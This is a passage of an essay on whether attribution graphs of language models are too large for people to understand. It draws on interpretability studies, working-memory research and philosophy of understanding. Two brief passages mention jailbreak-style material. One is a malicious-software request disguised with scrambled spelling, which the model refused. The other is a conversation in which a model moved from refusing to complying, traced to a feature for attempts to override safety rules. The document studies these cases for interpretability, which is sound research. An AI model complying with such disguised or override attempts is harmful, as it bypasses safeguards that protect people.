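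Grouping is necessary partly because features are often narrower than the concepts people want to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder imitates the model more accurately, but it also splits a single idea among more nodes, which someone then has to group.

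Grouping features also takes much judgement. In a graph for the sport Michael Jordan plays, one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues include it because it contributes to the answer on this prompt. This is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the group's label couldn't guess that the group includes such a feature. Ameisen and colleagues do not measure how coherent their groups are, but leave readers to judge.

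They also don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the published diagrams explain. They say this is deliberate, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but "boring". On an addition problem, for instance, many features represent only the fact that the text contains mathematics. These features don't explain how the model finds the answer, which is a good reason to leave them out of a diagram. As a result, the scores in the table apply to the pruned graphs, not to the diagrams that most readers see.

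### How often the method gives insight

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and it depends on their own judgement. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they warn that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

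Their best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model takes a shortcut at the same time, and the two-step account is incomplete.

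Ameisen and colleagues call their published accounts "necessarily simplified stories" of what is already a limited understanding. Lindsey and colleagues go further, writing that an accurate description of the mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This admission is important for the argument from size because these researchers have good reason to want their graphs to be readable.

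However, the graphs for the other three quarters of prompts weren't all too large to understand. Ameisen and colleagues list several limitations besides complexity. In one example, they disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. For instance, when the model recognises a famous name, it suppresses features that represent being unable to answer, and the graph doesn't show them.

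Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, of which B, 1945, was correct. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of features for the letter B earlier in the prompt. This explanation is easy to grasp but useless, because it doesn't explain how the model chose B over A and C. So an easily grasped explanation doesn't always provide understanding, and a large one may still provide some.

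Each attribution graph is also limited to one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, describes the graphs as "execution traces" and not general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare graphs for many prompts, and each prompt adds more nodes to consider.

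### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Researchers therefore change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects comes from such a test. They compared only the size of the effects, because influence has no sign, so a graph could score well even if it were wrong about which features strengthen others and which suppress them.

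A broader test compares the two models' responses to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in their activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects in the next layer or two than for its effects much later, although researchers often most want to explain the long chains.

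Some interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. When attention patterns are fixed, the effect of one feature on the next almost certainly matches the graph, because the two calculations are nearly the same. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the later, indirect effects also match. They often had to push features to negative values, not just switch them off, before the model's answer changed. In the acronym example, setting the "say _A" feature to the opposite of its normal value had little effect, and they saw one only at minus five times that value. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

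These experiments test whether a graph is accurate, not whether a person understands it. A computer can calculate all the influences and compare them with the measured effects without anyone looking at the graph. The case studies come closer to testing understanding, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects. But the same people made the diagrams and the predictions, and the predictions concerned a few supernodes, not hundreds of features.

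An experiment on addition illustrates the difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This makes sense if the model now added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against taking such arithmetic too seriously. Someone who understood the graph could predict in both cases that the last digit would change and the first would stay 9, but would get the exact answer right in only one.

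### Graph size in 2026

Later work has applied the method to other kinds of model, and the graphs are still large. *DifFRACT* (2026) studies a model that generates images. After pruning at the default settings, its median graph had 310 nodes when explaining a feature in the image part of the model and 493 when explaining one in the text part. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts worked out the final circuit from each graph. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the researchers limited the graphs even before pruning by computing edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs didn't fit well in memory.

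Graphs pruned at the same threshold can differ greatly in size. Keeping 70% of the influence left 27 nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph, but about 585 in the graphs of Gemma-2-2B in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The two studies used different models, prompts and types of transcoder, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these. In 15 of the Gemma graphs, human annotators grouped an average of 33.7 features into 6.6 supernodes. The annotated features were only about 6% of those that remained at this threshold, so most of the reduction came from leaving features out, not from grouping them.

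Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much a graph depends on the threshold by pruning the same graphs with nine combinations of node and edge settings. On average, two versions of a Gemma-2-2B graph shared only about a third of their combined edges. A reader of one version could therefore learn about many connections that are missing from another, even though both came from the same model and prompt.

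In one analysis with three pruning settings, a much smaller core of 625 edges among 61 nodes survived all three and carried 78% of the total edge weight. This core was the graph that the strictest setting produced, because the settings differed only in strictness. To reach 96% of the weight, Parekh needed 1,184 nodes and 36,350 edges, 58 times as many edges as in the core.

Edge weight may overstate how much such a core explains. In a separate experiment on 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activity of the core's nodes with their activity on a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. Replacing the core produced 57% of the shift that came from replacing every node that at least one setting had kept, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen nodes produced 20%. All the prompts were short and factual, so the proportions could differ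 for more complex behaviour.

Longer texts produce larger graphs, because every token adds features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the number of nodes by averaging a model's activity over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and training features on the averages. They estimate that a 250-token conversation with ten turns would have about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000, counting only four layers.

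Der and colleagues tried this on a conversation of 14 turns in which the model first refused the user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Default pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, which is still far too many to read. They then traced the strongest connections back from the nonsense by hand and grouped similar features. In the resulting diagram, features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers lead to a feature for attempts to override a model's safety rules, which leads to one for repetitive text.

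When they tried to draw the same diagram with ordinary features for single tokens, they found no feature for attempts to override the rules. Instead, the path led to features for chemical names and for JSON, a data format, which made no sense as an explanation. The larger units therefore gave a shorter and more informative explanation, but they lost detail. The edge weights of the averaged features also agreed less well with interventions than those of the ordinary features. For all types of feature, this agreement declined as conversations became longer.

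Better transcoders leave less of the computation to error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts for a new transcoder design. So even with this design, an average of 38% of the influence on the output doesn't trace back to the prompt through named features. On average, 360 features were active at once, so these scores don't come from especially small graphs.

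Researchers have also begun to explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs hold fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) divide the match between a head's query and key into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. In the question about the Second World War, they found that some heads attend to the correct option because of features for correct answers. When they suppressed these features on option B and activated them on another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. This explains what the original graph left out, although error nodes kept them from finding out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

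Neuronpedia, a public website for examining the insides of language models, now offers a different extension. According to its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University adds attention nodes to the graphs, and users can generate them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

These additions make the graphs more informative but add a great deal to read. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, 10,000 pairs of features might contribute to a single head's attention between those positions. Many heads can also be involved. In an example about a repeated name, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all the model's heads to change its answer.

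## How much structure people can hold in mind

Nobody could keep a graph of several hundred nodes in mind at once, but it is less obvious how small a graph would have to be. Psychologists have studied such limits since the 1950s, and their estimates depend on whether they count separate items, familiar groups of items or the relations between items. All three matter for a circuit.

### Seven chunks or four

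*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. They usually managed about seven items. In one experiment, people could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) and about five words drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Each digit carries one bit of information and each word about ten, so the five words contained more than five times as much information as the nine digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

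Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group that a person treats as one item in memory, so what counts as a chunk depends on what the person has learned. Someone learning Morse code first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and later whole words and phrases.

Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith that shows how much this can achieve. Few people can repeat the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 after one hearing. But the digits can be split into threes (101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110), and each of the eight possible groups can be given a number from 0 to 7. The list then becomes 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6, which most people can repeat and translate back. Smith spent five or ten minutes teaching codes of this kind to 20 people. They could then repeat more binary digits than before, but the improvement was smaller than he had expected. He then drilled himself until he could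 repeat about 40. Miller thought the translation had to become almost automatic, because otherwise people lose the next group while they are still translating the last one.

Miller's seven was only a rough estimate. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later evidence and argued for a limit of three to five chunks. In one common test, people briefly see an array of coloured squares and then say whether one of them has changed colour. Researchers estimate how many squares a person kept in mind by the formula

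capacity = number of squares × (share of changes noticed + share of unchanged squares recognised as unchanged − 1)

Someone who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time in both cases has a capacity of 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or 4. Someone who only guesses is right half the time and scores zero.

Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, cite several studies that put the number at six or more. In their own experiments, people scored higher on a test of memory for squares when they saw the squares for five seconds instead of about an eighth of a second, probably because the extra time let them group the squares. A different task gave an estimate one unit higher than the brief version of the squares test. Morra and colleagues suggest that people use one unit of capacity to carry out the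 squares task, and that the test doesn't count this unit. So part of the disagreement may be about what to count.

Whether the limit is four or seven makes no difference for a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it could matter for a simplified diagram. The human annotations of the Gemma-2-2B graphs have an average of 6.6 groups, which is below seven but above four.

### Relations between variables

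Readers of a large circuit diagram might remember its components but confuse how they are connected. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found a similar kind of confusion when people memorized lists of words and were tested on one word at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that weren't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but confused where each one belonged.

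Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested relations more directly, using statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose that, in clay soil, a fertiliser adds 6 cm to a plant's height in the sun but only 2 cm in the shade, a difference of 4 cm. In sandy soil, it adds 3 cm in the sun and 2 cm in the shade, a difference of 1 cm. The effect of the fertiliser now depends on the light in a way that itself depends on the soil. This is a three-way interaction, and its size is

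(6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 cm.

When each variable has two values, calculating the three-way interaction between fertiliser, light and soil takes eight measurements of plant height, one for each combination. Nobody can find it by looking at one variable at a time. A four-way interaction takes 16 measurements and a five-way interaction takes 32.

Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics to fill in incomplete sentences so that they matched bar graphs of interactions among two to five variables. The participants were used to interpreting this type of data, but the variables were fictitious, to keep them from breaking the problems into familiar chunks, according to the press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. One comment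 on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005).

Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process about four related variables at most. Participants could look at the graphs, so they didn't have to remember the data. The result fits the view of Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2001), in *Processing capacity limits are not explained by storage limits*, that limited storage only partly explains why relations are hard to process. However, problems with more variables also need more bars, so the larger graphs may have caused some of the difficulty.

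People who can hold only four interacting variables in mind may still be able to understand a node with more than four neighbours. The edge weights in an attribution graph add up, so a person can go through 133 edges one at a time and keep only a running total. The position and name signals in the indirect object identification circuit also roughly add up, so someone can learn the effect of each separately.

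The limit is more serious when the effect of one component depends on several others. Ablating the three name movers in that circuit has little effect because backup heads take over, so adding up the heads' normal contributions doesn't predict the result. If each of the three name movers and eight backups can be on or off, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. A simple rule might cover most of them, but without one, a person can't work them out by considering one head at a time. Attention patterns raise a similar problem because they depend on pairs of features at different positions.

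Halford also warned that overloaded people may switch to a simplified version of the task without taking everything into account. The University of Queensland gives this as a risk in emergency work such as firefighting. It could also happen to someone reading a circuit, who might then feel that the circuit had become clear.

### What chunking would require of a circuit

Experts in a field can take in much more of its material than beginners can. In the early 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon inferred that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as a chunk.

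Chunking doesn't explain everything experts can do. In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled people also have a "long-term working memory". With practice, they can quickly store new information in long-term memory and keep in mind only the cues they need to retrieve it. For example, a reader interrupted in the middle of a story can usually pick it up again without much trouble, although no one could keep all the earlier pages in short-term memory.

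Chunking would help with circuits if the same parts recurred and had stable roles. Smith's code worked because 101 always corresponded to 5 and vice versa. The evidence for this in circuits is mixed. Under one search method in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits for different tasks shared many of their attention heads and MLP blocks. But a component can recur without having the same role each time, as Haklay and colleagues found when they re-examined a supposed previous token head.

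Features may be harder to learn in this way. No single feature was active on all of Ameisen and colleagues' "during" prompts, so someone who had studied the graph for one prompt might find different features in the graph for the next. Types of component are probably more useful to learn than individual components. A researcher who knows what an induction head does can apply that knowledge to other induction heads, just as a chess player can recognise a familiar formation on either side of the board.

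Grouping features into a supernode doesn't automatically create a chunk. A reader can recover the digits 101 from the name 5, but can't work out from the label "say D_" which six features are in the group or what they connect to. Someone who has studied those features may be able to treat the group as one item and recall its contents when necessary, but someone who sees only the finished diagram can't.

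### Reading network diagrams

Most experiments on reading network diagrams use much smaller graphs than researchers get from language models. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, surveyed 152 studies and found a median of 49.5 nodes and 73 edges. Most studies that used graphs with more than 500 nodes let people explore a part at a time, so they provide little evidence of how large a graph people can read as a whole.

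Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues tested 22 people with a background in computer science to find the limit (*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, 2020). Each diagram showed a graph with two highlighted nodes, and the participants had to find the shortest path between them and say how many nodes lay on it, or answer "unsure". The 42 graphs had between 25 and 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. The participants couldn't use the mouse to highlight connections or move anything.

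They found the task very difficult. The table shows the sizes from which they were wrong or unsure more than half the time.

| Edges per node | Nodes | Total edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

On graphs with at least 75 nodes and six edges per node, people were right only about one time in six, as one would expect from guessing. Yoghourdjian and colleagues also measured pupil size and electrical brain activity, which can both indicate mental effort. In pupil size and most of the brain measurements, the signs of effort increased as the task became harder, then decreased on the hardest graphs. The researchers suspect that people had given up, sometimes even when they still gave an answer.

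Pruned attribution graphs can be well beyond this range. Even Parekh's small core of 61 nodes has about ten edges per node, while Yoghourdjian and colleagues limited their graphs to six edges per node because denser ones became unreadable in pilot tests. Finding one path is also much easier than grasping a whole graph, so people who can't find the path are very unlikely to grasp the whole.

However, the diagrams may have been difficult mainly because of how they looked. Edges cross more often as a graph grows, and features of the whole drawing, such as its size and the number of crossings, generally affected difficulty more than features of the shortest path did. A different layout might have helped, and a computer can find the shortest path in a graph of this size almost instantly. Attribution graphs also have labels and edge weights, and researchers can view one node's connections at a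 time. The experiment shows how little people can get from a dense, static picture, but researchers don't normally work with circuits that way.

### Using explanations of different sizes

Other experiments have tested whether people can use an explanation, usually one far smaller than a circuit. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed number and added up the results. One version used two features and the other used eight, but their rounded predictions were the same for the apartments in the main comparisons. Some participants could see the numbers the model used, and others saw only its predictions.

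In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. That model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember. People who could see the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who couldn't see how the model worked, and the second experiment gave the same result. The additional information apparently made guessing harder, although people who could see the eight-feature model could have calculated its predictions exactly with a pencil in a few minutes.

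The participants also had to notice when the model was wrong. It priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the model's numbers corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed them and kept them from noticing that the apartment was odd. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. It was also absent in an experiment where people made their own estimates before they saw the model.

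The number of features had no strong effect on whether people noticed the mistake, and the experiment with the warning used only the two-feature model, so this result is not evidence about size. People can easily hold two numbers in mind. Those who missed the mistake even with this small model may have been looking at the model instead of the apartment, or the model's high price estimate may have influenced their own.

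*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the size of explanations in more detail. Its explanations were lists of two, five or ten lines, with rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. They made the most mistakes on the last task, which resembles predicting the effect of an ablation.

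Longer lists slowed people down by about a second per line, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each extra intermediate concept, such as a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules, added about six seconds. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This may be partly because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed and left out anyone who had failed the practice questions. They recruited 900 people, and 367 remained after the exclusions.

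The difference between lines and concepts may have more to do with how much of each people had to use. They could search a longer list for the relevant rule and skip the others, but they needed every concept to reach the answer. If the same is true of circuits, a large graph may not be much of a burden to someone asking about only a small part of it.

Lage and colleagues found that people were about 8 to 13 seconds slower when a repeated combination had its own name. The researchers had expected the opposite, since naming the combination made the rules shorter. People may have lost time looking up the name's definition on another line. This is consistent with Miller's point that a code saves effort only once using it is nearly automatic, and it suggests that labelled supernodes could slow down a reader seeing them for the first time.

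### Time, notes and practice

These experiments give good support to the argument from size's claim that people can grasp only a little at once, when the relations are unfamiliar and people have to consider them together, without help. Halford and colleagues used fictitious variables so that prior knowledge wouldn't help, and Yoghourdjian and colleagues didn't let participants interact with the graphs. No participant could spend weeks studying one graph, taking notes and trying out interventions, as a researcher can. Measurements of memory also can't settle whether understanding a circuit requires having all of it in mind at once.

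Reading bar graphs and predicting apartment prices are also very different tasks from understanding a circuit. Even the automated scores for people's groupings of the Gemma graphs don't measure what the annotators understood. A more direct test would be to prune the graph of one behaviour to several sizes, give each version to different people, and ask them to predict the effects of ablations they hadn't seen. Giving some people an hour and others several weeks with notes and software would also show how much of the difficulty remains after practice.

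## Whether understanding requires grasping the whole explanation

The argument from size assumes that a person must hold a whole explanation in mind at once to understand anything through it. Memory experiments can't test this assumption, because it is about what understanding is. Philosophers have examined it by imagining someone without the usual human limits and asking what that person would still lack.

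Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked them all. At one step, a variable v is greater than 1 because, one step earlier, v was greater than 0.8 and two other variables were each greater than 0.1. Susan knows all these values, but she may not know that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that she knows a great deal but lacks understanding.

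Surveying every step is not enough for understanding. To confirm the value of v, Susan has to look at the values that went into it, so checking a step shows her what it directly depends on. But she could confirm that each of a million steps follows from the ones before and still have no idea which starting values mattered to the final result. The example doesn't show that she needs to think about all the steps together, however. She needs to know how they depend on one another, and she could know this about some of them and not others.

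### What someone who understands can do

Beisbart describes what Susan lacks with the help of a list that the philosopher Alison Hills published in 2016. Suppose that p is the fact to be explained and q is its explanation. According to Hills, someone who understands why p can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p from the information that q
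4. conclude that p\* from the information that q\*, where p\* and q\* are similar to p and q but not the same
5. give the explanation q when told that p
6. give the explanation q\* when told that p\*

Most of these abilities are fairly easy for anyone who knows the explanation. But Beisbart considers it extremely demanding to predict the result of a changed cause (4) or to find the cause of a changed result (6). For example, the climate model HadCM3 predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist with both abilities could say how that figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, and what change to the model would produce a rise of 0.32 metres instead.

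In the circuit for indirect object identification, the S-inhibition heads send one signal about which position to avoid and another about which name to avoid. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict, without running the network, which name the model would prefer if the name signal were reversed and the position signal stayed the same. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the logit difference would be 2.31 − 0.99, or 1.32, so the model would still prefer "Mary", but by less. A reader who remembers only that the position signal counts for more than the name signal can get the right answer without arithmetic, and needs to know very little about the other 22 heads.

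Working backwards from a result to its cause is harder. Suppose the model now prefers "John" by about one point. Reversing the position signal could explain this, since it gave a measured difference of −0.99. But so could ablating all the MLP blocks after the first, which gave −1.1, and the circuit explanation doesn't cover those blocks. To identify the right cause, the reader has to know what else could have produced the same result, including changes to parts that the explanation leaves out. This requires much broader knowledge than predicting does, although the reader can still consider the possible causes one at a time.

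A researcher could also answer such questions by experiment. Beisbart objects that rerunning a simulation can take a lot of computing time. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours for each simulated month on one type of processor, so 110 years would take 220 days. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-2 small, which processes a sentence almost instantly. But rerunning a network shows only what happens, and a person can do it without having any explanation. Climate scientists who varied the settings of HadCM3 in 2007 found only small changes in the predicted warming, and wrote that the next stage would be to understand why. Hills' questions are therefore a good test of a circuit explanation only if the reader answers them from the explanation. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer together could count as understanding.

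### Accounts that seem to require the whole

Many philosophers think that understanding consists in grasping connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several such views. Jonathan Kvanvig emphasises how a person combines separate pieces of information into a unified body. Stephen Grimm compares what people grasp to a map of what depends on what. On his view, a person who understands a system must be able to anticipate whether and how a change in one variable will affect the others.

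One map in the encyclopedia has six variables. Y affects X both directly and through S. The other arrows run from Z to S, from S to R and from X to W. Suppose that raising Y by 1 directly raises X by 2, but also raises S by 1, which lowers X by 2. The two effects cancel out, so someone who knew only about the direct arrow would wrongly predict that X rises by 2. To predict the effect on X correctly, a person has to know the three arrows connecting Y, S and X, but can ignore Z, R and W.

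A person therefore needs to grasp every route that matters between the change and the result. In a densely connected attribution graph, the routes from an early feature to the output might include most of the graph, but a question about two neighbouring features might involve only one edge. Accounts like Kvanvig's and Grimm's explain what Susan is missing, but they don't imply that a person has to grasp all the connections to understand any of them.

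Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that is harder for large explanations to meet. According to Kelp's summary in *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Gao and colleagues did something like this when they predicted that a very long list would mislead their bracket-counting network. A graph would fail the test if its consequences became clear only after someone had added up thousands of edges. But the criterion doesn't require a view of every part, and Gao and colleagues made their prediction without one.

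Kelp thinks even this criterion is too demanding, and gives an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Galileo imagined tying a light object to a heavy one. If heavier objects fell faster, the light one should slow the pair down, but the pair is also heavier than either object and so should fall faster than both. Someone who sees the contradiction understands why falling speed can't depend on weight, even without a theory of gravity. People can understand something about a network in the same way. For example, they can see that any network that reliably completes Wang and colleagues' sentences must use the repeated name, even if they know nothing about its attention heads.

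Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Students who have crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that Wilkenfeld, who teaches the subject, hasn't memorised, but he understands it better because he can reconstruct it from a few basic facts and rules. One of his fellow graduate students once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

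Wilkenfeld measures length by adding the length of a general rule to the length of whatever the rule leaves unspecified. A string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones is long, but the rule for producing it is short. If ten digits break the pattern, one also has to list their positions. Each position takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes about 100 bits. If 400 digits break the pattern, the list takes about 4,000 bits, and writing out the original 1,000 digits would be shorter. A large circuit could likewise have a short description if most of its components followed a few rules, but not if most of them were exceptions.

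Wilkenfeld accepts that compression helps only if people can use it to reconstruct what they need, which they can't do with a compressed computer file. *Compressing Graphs* combines this idea with Grimm's by modelling what a person understands as a graph that can be compressed.

Wilkenfeld's account counts against the premise that one must grasp the whole at once, since people who have a good short representation don't need to keep everything else in mind. But it also partly supports the argument from size, because an explanation that nobody could shorten in a usable way would provide little understanding, though it might still provide some. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he came home late when he tells her a meeting ran long, but his spouse, who has been stuck in meetings before, understands it better.

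### Understanding by degrees and in parts

Kelp defines maximal understanding of a phenomenon as knowledge that is fully comprehensive and maximally well connected. The closer people come to this ideal, the better they understand the phenomenon. They count as understanding it if they know enough for the task at hand. By this standard, a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-2 small uses repeated names may need only a few facts about the circuit, while someone who has to guarantee that no unusual sentence will make the model fail needs far more.

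Understanding an event depends as much on connecting the facts as on how many of them a person knows. Kelp imagines someone who knows that a substance turned litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the substance was an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. But the person learned each fact from a different source, in a different language, and has never put them together. Learning more facts in the same way would not help much, even if the person eventually knew everything about the event. Susan has the same problem, and it can arise with only four facts, so size can't be the only obstacle to understanding an explanation.

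If Kelp is right, grasping the whole explanation would improve a person's understanding, but they could have some understanding without it. The argument from size would then be wrong to make a condition for ideal understanding a requirement for any understanding. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2022) go further and argue that grasping isn't a reasonable condition even for ideal understanding. That is difficult to accept for circuits, because a person who had a complete list of components but no grasp of how they fit together could answer hardly any of the questions that researchers want the explanation for.

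Kelp also objects to defining understanding by what a person can do. A being that knew everything but could not draw inferences would still seem to understand everything, since it would already know what follows from what. The objection may be right, but it makes little difference to human readers. Nobody can memorise the answers to every possible question about a network, so people have to work them out, and their ability to do so is the best evidence that they understand.

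Sullivan argues in *Understanding: Not Know-How* that understanding why something happens involves the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge. Even knowing that a traffic light is red arguably requires being able to notice if it changes. If Sullivan is right, there is no reason to think that understanding needs a special mental act of grasping everything at once. Susan would need to learn more about what depends on what, but she could do so piece by piece.

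People understand many familiar machines in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. A mechanic can predict the effects of a flat battery without thinking about the exhaust. Programmers likewise rely on modules whose code they may never have read. An ability can also cover far more than anyone could think about at once. For example, English speakers can understand an enormous number of sentences, one at a time.

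The encyclopedia also distinguishes what a person understands from the representation they use to understand it. A map of Manhattan helps people understand how the streets are laid out, and they can use it to find routes without memorising it. An attribution graph plays the same role for a reader who has to understand a network's behaviour. It should not matter whether the graph is in the reader's head or on a screen, as long as the reader can find the relevant part and reason with it.

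People who know a system only in parts may overestimate how well they understand it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong. A simple diagram of the whole could produce the same false confidence. This is a good reason to judge understanding by the questions people can answer rather than by whether the explanation seems clear to them.

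### When the parts interact

The comparison with engines works best when the parts affect one another in a few known ways. Someone who had studied each class of heads in the indirect object identification circuit separately would wrongly expect the model to fail without its name movers. To correct that prediction, they would only need to learn that the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Knowing the parts separately is therefore not enough, but it may be enough to also learn a few relations between them, without grasping everything at once.

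This is practical only if there aren't too many relations to learn. A graph of 300 nodes has 44,850 possible pairs. If the nodes fell into 30 modules of ten, and each module affected the others only as a unit, there would be 45 pairs inside each module, or 1,350 in all, and 435 pairs of modules. The total would be 1,785, about a twenty-fifth as many. Someone interested in a single module would need to consider only its 45 internal pairs and its relations to the other 29 modules.

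Real circuits don't always divide so neatly. The sets of heads that exposed gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit could include heads from several classes, so nobody would have found them by studying one class at a time. But even someone who understood the whole circuit perfectly wouldn't have seen the gaps, because they must come from something outside it.

A reader who relies on part of an explanation needs some reason to think that the rest doesn't matter to the question. An experiment can often provide one. If a researcher ablates everything outside a module and the effect remains, the reader can ignore the other parts without understanding them. But the experiment covers only the texts the researcher tried. GPT-2 small usually failed when the object was "the keys", and someone who had tested only sentences about other objects would not have discovered this.

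### Whether a long explanation is a worse one

Philosophers of science also disagree about how much detail belongs in an explanation. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposed starting with a description of the causal process that implies the event, then removing or generalising details that make no difference, as long as the description still implies the event. If a grey stone breaks a window, the explanation omits the stone's colour and replaces its exact weight with the statement that it was heavy enough. By this rule, an explanation that includes the colour is worse, even though everything in it is true.

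Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that an explanation of a mechanism gets better as it includes more of the relevant details. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that more details are always better, and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. Scientists may have good practical reasons to leave out even relevant details.

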